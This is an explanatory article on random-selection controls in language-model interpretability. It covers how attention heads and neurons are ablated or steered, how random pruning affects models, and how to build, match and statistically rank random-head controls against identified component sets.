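# Random-head and random-mask controls in ablation and steering experiments on language models

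## What does a random-selection control test?

A random-selection control tests whether the parts of a neural network thought to produce a behaviour affect it more than randomly chosen parts do. A researcher who suspects ten parts of a language model removes or edits them and measures how the behaviour changes, then does the same to ten parts chosen at random. If removing or editing the random parts changes the behaviour just as much, the first result is no evidence that the suspected ten are special. These controls are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

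### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position, which it updates layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. In a standard model, each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP block.

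An attention block consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. At each position a head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, and takes the weighted sum of what it reads there. The result is a short vector, often 64 or 128 numbers, so the model multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, to bring it up to the width of the residual stream. Software usually does this for all the heads of a layer in one multiplication. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the outcome is the same as if each head had its own block of the matrix and added its own product to the stream. For a layer with H heads:

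x′ = x + g₁W₁r₁ + g₂W₂r₂ + … + g_H W_H r_H

Here x is the residual stream before the attention block, x′ is the stream after it, r₁ is the result of head 1, and W₁ is that head's block of the output projection. Each g is a gate set to 1 or 0, and every gate is 1 in the intact model. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, added such gates to the formula to run removal experiments. Setting g₁ to 0 deletes head 1's term and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Later layers then receive a slightly different stream, so the effects can spread.

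The gate has to act before the attention block's output projection, because the projection mixes the heads. This is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing script that zeroed a head-sized slice of the block's output after the projection. On GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the per-head effects from the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

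The MLP block works on each position separately. Its output is σ(xW_in)W_out, in the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The block multiplies its input x by the matrix W_in, applies a non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by W_out. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. A model has far more neurons than heads or MLP blocks, and far more weights than neurons. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total, 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, and billions of weights.

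### Removing and editing them

To ablate a component is to remove its contribution. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with a 0 for each head, neuron, weight or coordinate to be removed. The cardinality of a set is the number of components in it, and the sparsity of a mask is the share of components it removes. A mask that removes 10 heads out of 1,024 has a sparsity of just under 1%.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies it to neurons, setting the activations of all neurons in a detected set to 0 at every token position except the first. But if a head's output is normally close to some non-zero vector, zeroing it gives later layers an input they never received in training, which may cause part of the damage. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) therefore prefer mean ablation in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified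 Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over the dataset, which removes what the head contributes about the particular input but keeps its average contribution.

Steering changes a model's behaviour at run time by altering activations instead of removing them. The simplest way is to add a fixed vector to a head's output. Stöhr and colleagues, who work on models that answer questions about images, use a rule that depends on the input:

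h ← h + α⟨h − μ, v⟩v

Here h is the head's output, μ is its average, α is the strength of the edit, and v is a unit vector that separates, for example, "left" answers from "right" answers. The term in brackets measures how far the output lies from its average along v, and the edit moves the output further in the same direction. Editing at most 1% of the heads in the models' language component raised accuracy on spatial questions by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

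Ablation tests whether the model depends on a set of heads, while steering tests whether those heads can be used to change the answer. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) call these properties necessity and steerability in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* A set of heads can have either property without the other. For example, steering a head may change the answer even though the model makes little use of that head without steering.

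### The inference and its rival

Researchers usually localise a behaviour by using a discovery method to pick out a set of components S, the identified set. They then ablate or edit S, and if the behaviour changes, they conclude that the model produces the behaviour through S.

When ablating a set of components changes a model's behaviour, ablating any other set of the same size might have changed it in the same way. Li and Subramani explain this in terms of capacity. A network that has lost some of its components is smaller, so some loss of accuracy, a generic sparsification effect, is to be expected even if those components had nothing to do with the task.

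*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests whether the harm from ablation comes from the disturbance itself. Replacing a block's output with its mean shifts the residual stream, and some places in a network may be fragile to any shift of that size. For each block in a set of image classifiers, the paper compares the real mean ablation with a scrambled one, which adds a perturbation of the same size at the same place but shuffles its channels so that it no longer has any relation to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, real ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Scrambled ablation lowered it by almost exactly as much, with a 90% interval for the pooled difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2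 points more than scrambled ones. Shuffling a perturbation is not the same as choosing components at random, and these are vision models. Still, the disturbance explained nearly all of the accuracy loss in the MambaVision model but was clearly insufficient to explain it in DeiT-Small, and the ablation scores alone could not have revealed this difference.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that interpretability hypotheses often come without a concrete null outcome, a result that would count against them. A random-selection control supplies one. A random-head control applies the same intervention to the same number of randomly drawn heads, and a random-mask control does the equivalent for weights, neurons or coordinates at equal sparsity. For example, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroed the top k heads on each of two rankings,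 then zeroed k random heads, averaging the results over five random selections for each k.

### Ten heads out of 1,024

Take an invented model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, which refuses 90% of harmful requests. A discovery method has ranked the heads, and a researcher has named the top ten "refusal heads". The researcher zeroes those ten and measures the refusal rate, then restores them and does the same with a hundred random sets of ten. (There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so the random sets can only ever be a sample.)

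Suppose refusals fall to 30% when the ten identified heads are removed, but stay between 86% and 91% when any of a hundred random sets of ten is removed. The drop then depends on which heads are removed, not just on how many. Another set of ten could still matter as much, because a hundred random sets could easily miss it. Huang found a similar result for five GPT-2 heads on a task of copying a word from earlier in the text. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with an average of 0.029 for random sets of five. None of 1,000 random sets reached 0.412.

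Suppose ablating the ten identified heads lowers the refusal rate to 30%, but ablating random sets of ten heads lowers it to between 25% and 40%. The drop is real, but it is not evidence that the identified heads are "refusal heads", because ablating almost any ten heads would produce a similar drop. Perhaps a model that has lost ten heads writes garbled text, which contains few refusals. The identified heads may well still carry refusal, with the general damage large enough to hide their role. In that case, a milder ablation or a smaller set of heads might reveal the difference.

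If refusals stay near 90% whichever heads are ablated, the model does not need the identified ten as long as the rest is intact. The ten may still contribute to refusal, because other heads may do the same job or take it over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists such redundancy among the reasons why ablations can fail to change behaviour. Removing a single head also often makes no visible difference. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time, only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. An unchanged score may also have had no room to fall, as with GPT-2 small, which got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right before any ablation.

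Occasionally, removing random heads harms a model when removing the identified heads does not. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports this for Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell gene activity data. Removing up to 50 of the heads ranked highest for gene regulation caused no significant harm, while removing random heads did. This suggests that the ranking favoured heads that matter less to the model than most. Without the random sets, the result would have looked like ordinary redundancy.

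### Three claims about the same heads

When ten heads are called "refusal heads", a random-selection control directly tests only whether they matter more for refusal than ten heads chosen at random. The label can also mean that the heads matter more for refusal than for other tasks, such as arithmetic or French grammar, or that they detect harmful requests and turn the reply into a refusal.

Comparison with random sets cannot show that the identified heads are specific to refusal, because some heads matter far more than average for nearly everything a model does. If a discovery method merely found those heads, removing them would affect refusal more than removing random sets would, but the same would be true of arithmetic. Li and Subramani found this problem with sets of heads and MLP blocks. On five of their six tasks, removing the identified set clearly did more harm than removing a random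 set of the same size and make-up. Yet removing a task's own set lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the discovery method, than removing the sets identified for the other tasks.

Testing specificity requires measuring a second behaviour under the same ablation. Huang used arithmetic as the second task and log-probability as the measure. Ablating the five heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a gap, and about 27% did in a larger rerun. So although no random set had matched the five heads' effect on copying, the heads were not reliably specific to copying.

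A random-selection control gives even less support for the label given to the heads. Ten heads could be specific to refusal but respond only to rude wording, or just produce the apology that refusals tend to begin with. Huang therefore does not claim that the five GPT-2 heads carry out the copying algorithm, and lists activation patching (inserting a component's activity from one run of the model into another) among the further evidence that claim would need.

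### Random components and random weights

In another kind of "random" control, researchers apply the same interpretability method to a network with the same architecture but random weights instead of trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into candidate features, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, features from the randomised networks had interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. This comparison can show that a method produces plausible findings even when the network has learned nothing.

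A random-head control uses the same trained model and varies only which heads the researcher intervenes on. A network with random weights cannot replace this control, because it has no refusal behavior for an ablation to remove.

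## Can random pruning or masking change behaviour by itself?

Random pruning or masking can change behaviour by itself if it removes enough of the network. The amount needed depends on the model, the kind of component removed and, most of all, whether the network is retrained afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster.

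### How removing components changes a network

Removing heads usually shortens the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose a layer has 32 heads whose outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another. Removing any eight leaves √(24/32), or 87%, of the length of the sum. If all 32 outputs pointed in the same direction, removing eight would leave 75%. If some outputs cancel others, removing the cancelling outputs can make the sum longer.

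Most transformers also normalise the stream, rescaling it to a standard length before each block uses it. The scale depends on the whole stream, so removing some heads changes how strongly the next block receives everything else. Suppose the stream entering the layer is twice as long as the block's output and at right angles to it. Removing the eight heads then shortens the new stream by about 2.5%, and normalisation enlarges what is left by about 2.6%. This change is slight, but it happens whichever eight heads the researcher removes, and a mask spread over many layers repeats it in each layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give this coupling as one reason the effect of removing a head depends on which other heads are present.

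Mean ablation avoids some of the unfamiliar inputs that zeroing creates for later layers. It may still create others, because replacing many heads' outputs with their averages at once can produce a combination that no real text would.

Damage can also make a model less certain. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their scores shrinks from 2 to 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 88% to 73%. A model that always picks the most likely token still gives the same answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but an experiment that measures log-probability will show a drop.

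Removing heads sometimes helps, because an ordinary attention head's weights must add up to 1. When nothing relevant is present, the head still has to attend to something, and it picks up noise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses this in a simplified mathematical model of attention. When the data contain F hidden features, close to H − F of a layer's H heads can be removed without significant loss, so about one head per feature is enough. The experiment removed heads greedily, not at random, and rescaled the remaining output to its former size. Without the rescaling, the effect of the shrinkage described above could not have been separated from the effect of any lost information.

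### How many heads a model can spare

Besides removing heads one at a time, Michel and colleagues removed them cumulatively, starting with those to which the model's loss was least sensitive. A translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and the language model BERT 40%, before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, a model with just four encoder heads left lost 0.25 points. The heads that stayed open longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring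 word or linking a verb to its object.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers one theoretical explanation for this redundancy. In the task it studies, performance depends mainly on the combined size of the heads' keys, the vectors that heads compare to decide where to attend. A model with more of this capacity than it needs can do without some heads.

The two translation experiments don't show that random removal is harmless, because both teams chose which heads to remove, and Voita and colleagues also let the encoder adjust. Random sets are riskier because they can include important heads. Only four of the 96 encoder heads in Michel and colleagues' model significantly lowered translation quality when removed alone, but a random set of ten has a 36% chance of including at least one of them. A researcher who tries only one random set could therefore see almost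 no effect or real harm.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, did include random sets. They trained BERT on nine language tasks and pruned it for as long as it kept 90% of its performance. In one version they pruned heads and MLP blocks, and in another they pruned the smallest individual weights. They called what survived the "good" subnetwork. They compared it with a random subnetwork of the same size and with a "bad" one, built from the discarded parts and topped up at random where there were too few. Then they restored each subnetwork to BERT's original weights and trained it on the task again. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the full model's accuracy was 0.84, and always giving the commonest answer would score 0.35:

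| Subnetwork kept | Heads and MLP blocks, before retraining | Heads and MLP blocks, after retraining | Weights, before retraining | Weights, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Bad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Random pruning did a lot of damage here, even though most of the subnetworks kept over half of the model. Removing random weights reduced BERT's performance to the level of guessing. Removing random heads and MLP blocks did less damage, perhaps because it leaves the surviving heads intact, whereas a random weight mask damages every head. Its effect also varied more, with a mean accuracy of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.19 across five runs.

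Retraining almost erased the differences between sets of heads and MLP blocks. The good sets also varied with the random initialisation of the task-specific layer, overlapping only weakly in which heads they kept. Prasanna and colleagues observed that most heads had low importance scores and could be pruned with about equal success. Their comparison before retraining also favours the good sets somewhat, because they used the same data to choose the sets and to test them.

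### Shuffling a mask within each layer

A pruning mask may work well because it keeps the right weights, or only because it keeps the right number of weights in each layer. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested these explanations in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* by shuffling masks within each layer. If a mask keeps 50 of 100 weights in one layer and 10 of 100 in another, the shuffled mask still keeps 50 and 10, but at random positions. If it works as well as the original, the only useful information in the original was how many weights to keep in each layer.

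Researchers tested four methods that prune an image classifier before training. One of them, SNIP, estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss and removes those with the least effect. Under all four methods, networks trained with masks shuffled within each layer were at least as accurate as networks trained with the original masks. Yet the methods generally beat ordinary random pruning, which removes about the same share of every layer. A researcher who had used only that comparison could have wrongly concluded that SNIP's advantage came from finding important weights rather than a good density for each layer.

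Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. The pruning masks were no worse when the pruning step used scrambled pixels and random labels in place of the training images. Su and colleagues then replaced the pruning methods with a simple formula that keeps a smaller fraction of the weights in deeper layers, and chose which weights to keep at random. They called the resulting networks "random tickets", after the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that large networks contain small subnetworks that can train to full accuracy on their own. With 90% of its weights removed in this way, the image classifier VGG19 reached 93.77% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, against 93.70% for the full network and 93.65% for SNIP. In another classifier, ResNet32, a random ticket of the same sparsity matched SNIP (92.97% against 92.81%) but not the full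 network (94.62%).

Before training, one selection of a layer's weights does as well as another, which is unsurprising because the weights are random and none has acquired a role yet. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling barely changes the distribution of the weights that remain after pruning. But Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling lowers accuracy when the mask comes from a trained network and removes its smallest weights. Su and colleagues likewise found that subnetworks that keep their trained weights lose accuracy when those weights are shuffled within each layer. In ResNet32 at 95% sparsity, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 91.29%.

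Frankle and colleagues wondered whether any mask chosen before training could be sensitive to shuffling. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, have since found some that are. Their method gives every weight a probability of being kept and adjusts all the probabilities together while the weights stay fixed, so it can account for how the weights interact. It usually runs shortly after training begins, but it also works on an untrained network. In both cases, shuffling the masks within layers lowered accuracy, especially at high sparsity. With 1.44% of the weights left in ResNet-20, the usual version reached 80.3% accuracy, against 67.7% for SNIP. Its layer densities were similar to those of other methods, so the advantage probably comes from which weights it keeps. The experiments cover only image classifiers.

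### Retraining hides the choice of mask

In all these shuffling experiments, the researchers trained the network after applying the mask. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) measured how much this matters in language models. The study masks connections between token positions instead of whole heads. A small added component, called a gate, determines which earlier positions each head can draw on, and the study tests whether a trained gate does better than a random one.

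When a model with 31 million parameters was trained together with its gates, random gates did almost as well as trained ones. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 49.83 with random gates and 48.73 with trained ones, compared with 37.32 without gates. But when Aquino-Michaels froze a finished model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29, about the same as without gates. Random gates raised the frozen model's perplexity to 46.86.

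In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 10.71 with trained gates and 42.26 with random ones when all layers were frozen. When the attention weights in 8 of the 28 layers could adapt, the gap narrowed, with perplexity at 10.48 and 17.40. Nearly all of the improvement was with random gates, which suggests that the model had learned to compensate for them. Aquino-Michaels calls this "routing absorption".

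An ablation experiment on a finished language model resembles the frozen case, because the model is not trained further after the heads are removed. Random tickets are therefore poor evidence that random ablation is harmless. They are also poor evidence that an identified set of heads is unimportant, because a network that can learn to work without those heads may still depend on them before it is retrained.

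### Zeroing up to 800 heads

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, removed far more heads than most studies do, and removed them from models that were already trained. They used three sizes of StarCoder2, a model that writes code, with 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. The models had to fill in missing pieces of Java programs, such as a variable name or the end of a line.

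They first trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's answer would be right. Then they ranked the heads by SHAP value, which measures how much each input contributes to a classifier's prediction. They zeroed between 1 and 800 heads, where there were that many, choosing those with the highest values, the lowest values or values near zero. They compared each of these ablations with zeroing an equal number of random heads. Each condition covered 1,000 answers the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

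Zeroing random heads caused a gradual decline in correct answers, as did zeroing heads with values near zero. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values raised the number of correct answers, by up to 271 out of 2,000 in the largest model's end-of-line task. Zeroing more of them caused a collapse in which the model got every answer wrong. In the smallest model, the collapse on the end-of-line task came after zeroing 400 of the heads with the highest values or 200 of those with the lowest. Random sets of these sizes did some damage, but produced neither the early gain nor the sudden collapse.

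For random sets, Katzy and colleagues plot only the net change, which is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers lost. They give no separate counts, so it is unclear how often random removal changed an answer or corrected one. A net loss of 20 could mean that 20 right answers were lost and none gained, or that 120 were lost and 100 gained, which would be a much larger change in behaviour. Separate counts matter most when a researcher claims that removing certain heads corrects errors, because random disturbance will also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

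### Refusal

Pruning can also shift safety behaviour. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan et al., 2024) found that moderate pruning, without retraining, made several chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The pruning method, Wanda, removes weights that are small or that receive weak inputs. Its mask is not random, so the result does not establish that a random mask would have the same effect, but Wanda does not look for weights involved in refusal. If a researcher prunes supposed "compliance weights" and the model refuses more often, pruning unrelated to compliance might have produced the same increase.

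### When the effect is small and when it is large

Small random masks often have little effect. Huang's random sets of five heads barely affected copying in GPT-2 small, and pruning random weights matched in magnitude to an identified set can have almost no effect. Larger random masks soon hurt performance, even when the network is trained afterwards. Frankle and colleagues could randomly prune only 20% of the weights in the classifier VGG-16 before training and still reach full accuracy, whereas they could prune 93.1% by removing the smallest weights after training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), random pruning came close to carefully chosen masks only at sparsities of 10% to 20%, if at all.

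The location of the removed heads matters as well as their number. Michel and colleagues' translation model still produced reasonable translations with only 20% of the heads left in the layers that process the source sentence, or in those that process the translation so far. The heads that connect the translation to the source were much less dispensable, and removing more than 60% of them caused a catastrophic drop in quality. Heads also become more redundant during training. Early in the training of a smaller translation model, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. After ten passes through the training data, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

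Even similar models can respond very differently to losing random heads. In GPT-Neo, another openly available language model, removing random heads destroys copying. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of removing random heads in the model they are studying, with the same number of heads and the same task, because an estimate from another model may not apply.

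## How is a random-head control built and analysed?

To build and analyse a random-head control, a researcher:

1. fixes the intervention, including what replaces a head's output and at which token positions;
2. selects the identified heads using one batch of prompts, the discovery data;
3. draws R random sets with the same number of heads;
4. applies exactly the same intervention to the identified set and to every random set;
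5. scores all the sets on held-out prompts, which played no part in the selection;
6. ranks the identified set's score among the random sets' scores.

### Fixing the intervention

A random-head control cannot reveal a fault in the intervention itself, because the fault affects the identified and random sets alike. The script that Huang audited, for example, acted after the output projection, and its per-head effects were almost unrelated to the correct ones in GPT-2 small and in the smaller DistilGPT2, where the correlation was 0.001. The faulty script still produces a ranking, and its top five heads might well beat random sets run through it. Huang guarded against this with automatic tests, which confirm that the hook (the code that changes activations while the model runs) zeroes only the intended head's slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

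For mean ablation, Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* averages each head's output separately at each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, so ablating the head has no effect at that position. Li and Janson therefore pool the late positions into a single average. They do not ablate the first position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and carries no information about the input.

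### Selecting and scoring on different prompts

Selecting heads and testing them on the same prompts gives the identified set an unfair advantage. Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any real effect, and that their measured effects were random noise with standard deviation σ. The five highest measurements would average about 2.2σ, while random sets of five would average zero, with a standard deviation of σ/√5, or 0.45σ. The top five would then lie almost five standard deviations above the mean of the random sets through selection alone. Testing the selected heads on fresh prompts removes this advantage because the noise is different.

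Huang generated 200 copying prompts and split them into a discovery half and a held-out half before measuring any head. Each prompt consists of four words followed by the first three again, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn and used the discovery half to select the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the held-out half, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise contributed little to the selection, though Huang tried only one split.

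In *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for methods that predict the effects of interventions, Erramilli (2026) divided the work more finely, across three groups of prompts. The experiment used a copying task in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads. A prompt might pair A with red, B with blue and C with green, then repeat B, and the model should favour "blue" over the other two colours. Erramilli ranked the heads by their attention to the right value on the first group, ablated the top 32 individually on the second, and chose eight of them. Erramilli then compared those eight with control heads on the third group.

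### Choosing a measure with room to move

If the score cannot fall, ablating the identified heads will look as harmless as ablating random ones. This would happen on Huang's arithmetic questions, because GPT-2 small got none of them right. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but accuracy there could fall only if an ablation changed which word the model gave the highest probability. Huang therefore used the correct word's log-probability. Ablating the five selected heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is equivalent to cutting the word's probability by about a third.

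A floor effect may explain one of the results in Keng and Sun's *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026). They removed heads and MLP blocks from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, starting with the components that individually gave the most accurate answers, and compared this with random removal. On a task of choosing the right definition of a medical term, removing the top 20 components reduced accuracy to chance, while random removal lowered it more gradually. On a task of deciding whether a term is jargon, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. Keng and Sun concluded that the second task relies on many components. But the intact models scored only 58.8% and 53.1% on that task, where chance is 50%, so even a perfectly targeted ablation could not have lowered accuracy much more than random removal did.

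Some researchers avoid the problem by selecting prompts. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, kept only mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. Erramilli kept only prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B already favoured the right value by a clear margin, and set this rule before analysing any heads. This selection narrows the claim. Before filtering, the right value was the model's top choice among all possible next tokens only 24% of the time, so the result applies to a task the model can do when choosing among three options.

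### Drawing and matching the sets

The simplest random set contains the same number of heads as the identified set, drawn from the whole model without replacement. Because the sets are the same size, a difference in damage can't be due to removing more heads. Huang drew such sets from all 144 heads, so about one in six would contain at least one of the five selected heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* instead drew only from heads outside the selected set. The choice hardly matters for small sets, but if the identified set contains a large share of the important heads, excluding them leaves fewer important heads for the random sets.

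A researcher can also require the random heads to resemble the identified ones in other ways. Each extra requirement removes another explanation.

A layer-matched random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the identified set, so differences between layers cannot explain the result. Layers differ because heads in early layers can affect everything that follows, while heads in the last layer affect only the output. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads in 17 models on a pattern-completion task. Some of these were "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that differs from the rest. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it below 50%. The random sets were not matched by layer, so part of the difference could come from where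 the novelty heads are located.

Layer matching becomes impossible when the identified set takes up more than half of a layer. If the set contains 16 of a layer's 32 heads, the only possible control is the other 16, so it can't be chosen at random. *Thought Anchors* had this problem when ablating 512 heads, about 27% of the model. Where the identified set took up 60% of a layer, the control used the 60% with the lowest scores, so a third of the control heads in that layer were also identified heads. This overlap makes the two sets' effects more alike.

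In many recent models, heads are organised into key-value groups. Heads in a group share the same keys and values but have separate queries, the vectors that determine what a head looks for. A control head from the identified head's group can therefore read the same information, so any difference between their effects must come from where each head attends and how the model uses its output. In Qwen2.5-7B a group has seven heads, so each identified head has at most six possible controls from its group.

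A head's **output norm** is the length of the vector it produces. Removing a longer vector disturbs the residual stream more, whatever the vector represents, so matching random heads to the selected heads on norm keeps the size of the disturbance roughly equal. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which ablates neurons instead of heads, illustrates the problem. Its ablation effects were smaller at every training checkpoint when the selection method excluded neurons whose activity is large merely because of their position.

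**Attention pattern.** Heads may matter more simply because they attend to a certain kind of input. Kadir and Sonntag studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. For one control, they sorted heads into fifths by their average attention to unrelated images, and drew each replacement from the same layer and fifth so that it attended to images in general about as much as the original. When a fifth ran out of heads, they used the nearest one. This matching is useful for testing whether the heads locate the relevant part of an image, but not for testing whether heads matter because they attend to images, since the controls would share that property.

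### Matching on the effect itself

A researcher can match control heads to the identified heads on any variable except the effect that the experiment measures, because choosing controls by that effect settles the result in advance. If the researcher picks controls so that removing each one does as much harm as removing an identified head, the difference between the sets will be close to zero, however special the identified heads are. If the researcher picks controls already known to be harmless, the identified heads will always show the larger effect.

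Erramilli avoided this by choosing controls before measuring what their removal did. He paired each of the eight selected heads with a control from the same layer and key-value group, matching them on attention and output norms, "not causal outcomes". On 256 new prompts, mean ablation of the eight selected heads lowered the right value's lead over the wrong ones by 3.454, compared with 0.170 for the eight controls.

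The comparison is fair in that sense, but Erramilli deliberately chose controls whose attention showed little sign of copying, rather than drawing them at random. A random head from the same group might have helped with copying too, so random controls could have done more damage. The experiment also used only one control set, so it can't show how much the result would vary between sets.

### How the type of ablation changes both sides

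The type of ablation, such as zero or mean, affects which heads a researcher selects and how much damage ablating the random sets does. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information a component supplied about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads later layers, for example by making the model treat the sentence as a different one. A researcher who wants to know what a head contributes wants to measure deletion, but an ordinary ablation measures both.

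Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with whichever constant harms the model least. This constant, like zero or the mean, contains no information about the input, so any additional harm from zero or mean ablation must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, which means that about nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect came from spoofing.

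The ablation methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared them with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Selecting the top five heads by zero ablation could therefore favour heads whose zeroed output disrupts the model over heads that supply information.

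Spoofing can inflate the random sets' scores more than the identified set's. When Erramilli repeated the comparison with zero ablation, the selected heads' effect rose by 18%, from 3.454 to 4.080, but the control heads' effect tripled, from 0.170 to 0.528. The difference grew slightly, while the ratio fell from about 20 to about 8. A paper that reports only the difference or only the ratio could therefore make the evidence look stronger or weaker because of the ablation method.

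Sometimes the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference, though a researcher has to try both to find out. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

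Using optimal ablation with random sets takes a lot of compute, because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated, and a researcher would have to fit new ones for every random set. Fitting them only for the identified set would reduce that set's measured effect and leave the random sets' effects unchanged.

### The rank p-value

Suppose the identified set has no special importance and could just as well have come from the same lottery as the R random sets. Then all R + 1 sets are on an equal footing, and the identified set is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from first to last. If b random sets score at least as high as the identified set, the probability of a ranking this good or better is

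p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

With R random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), which occurs when no random set reaches the identified set's score. This minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random sets and 1/1,001, or about 0.001, with 1,000. A researcher needs at least 19 random sets to reach 0.05.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using b/R, the share of random sets that did at least as well as the identified set, as the p-value produces too many false positives. If one of 20 random sets does at least as well, b/R is 0.05, which many researchers would accept as significant. But a set with no special importance has a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of ranking that high. If no random set does as well, b/R is zero, which would mean that the result could not have occurred by chance. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the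 corrected formula, (b + 1)/(R + 1), as counting the identified set as one of the draws.

The formula is exact if every draw is a different set and none is the identified set. When draws can repeat, the true p-value is slightly lower. According to Phipson and Smyth, the formula overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when there are 1,000 alternative sets, and by less when there are more. Huang's five heads have 10,164 alternative sets from the same layers, so the error is negligible.

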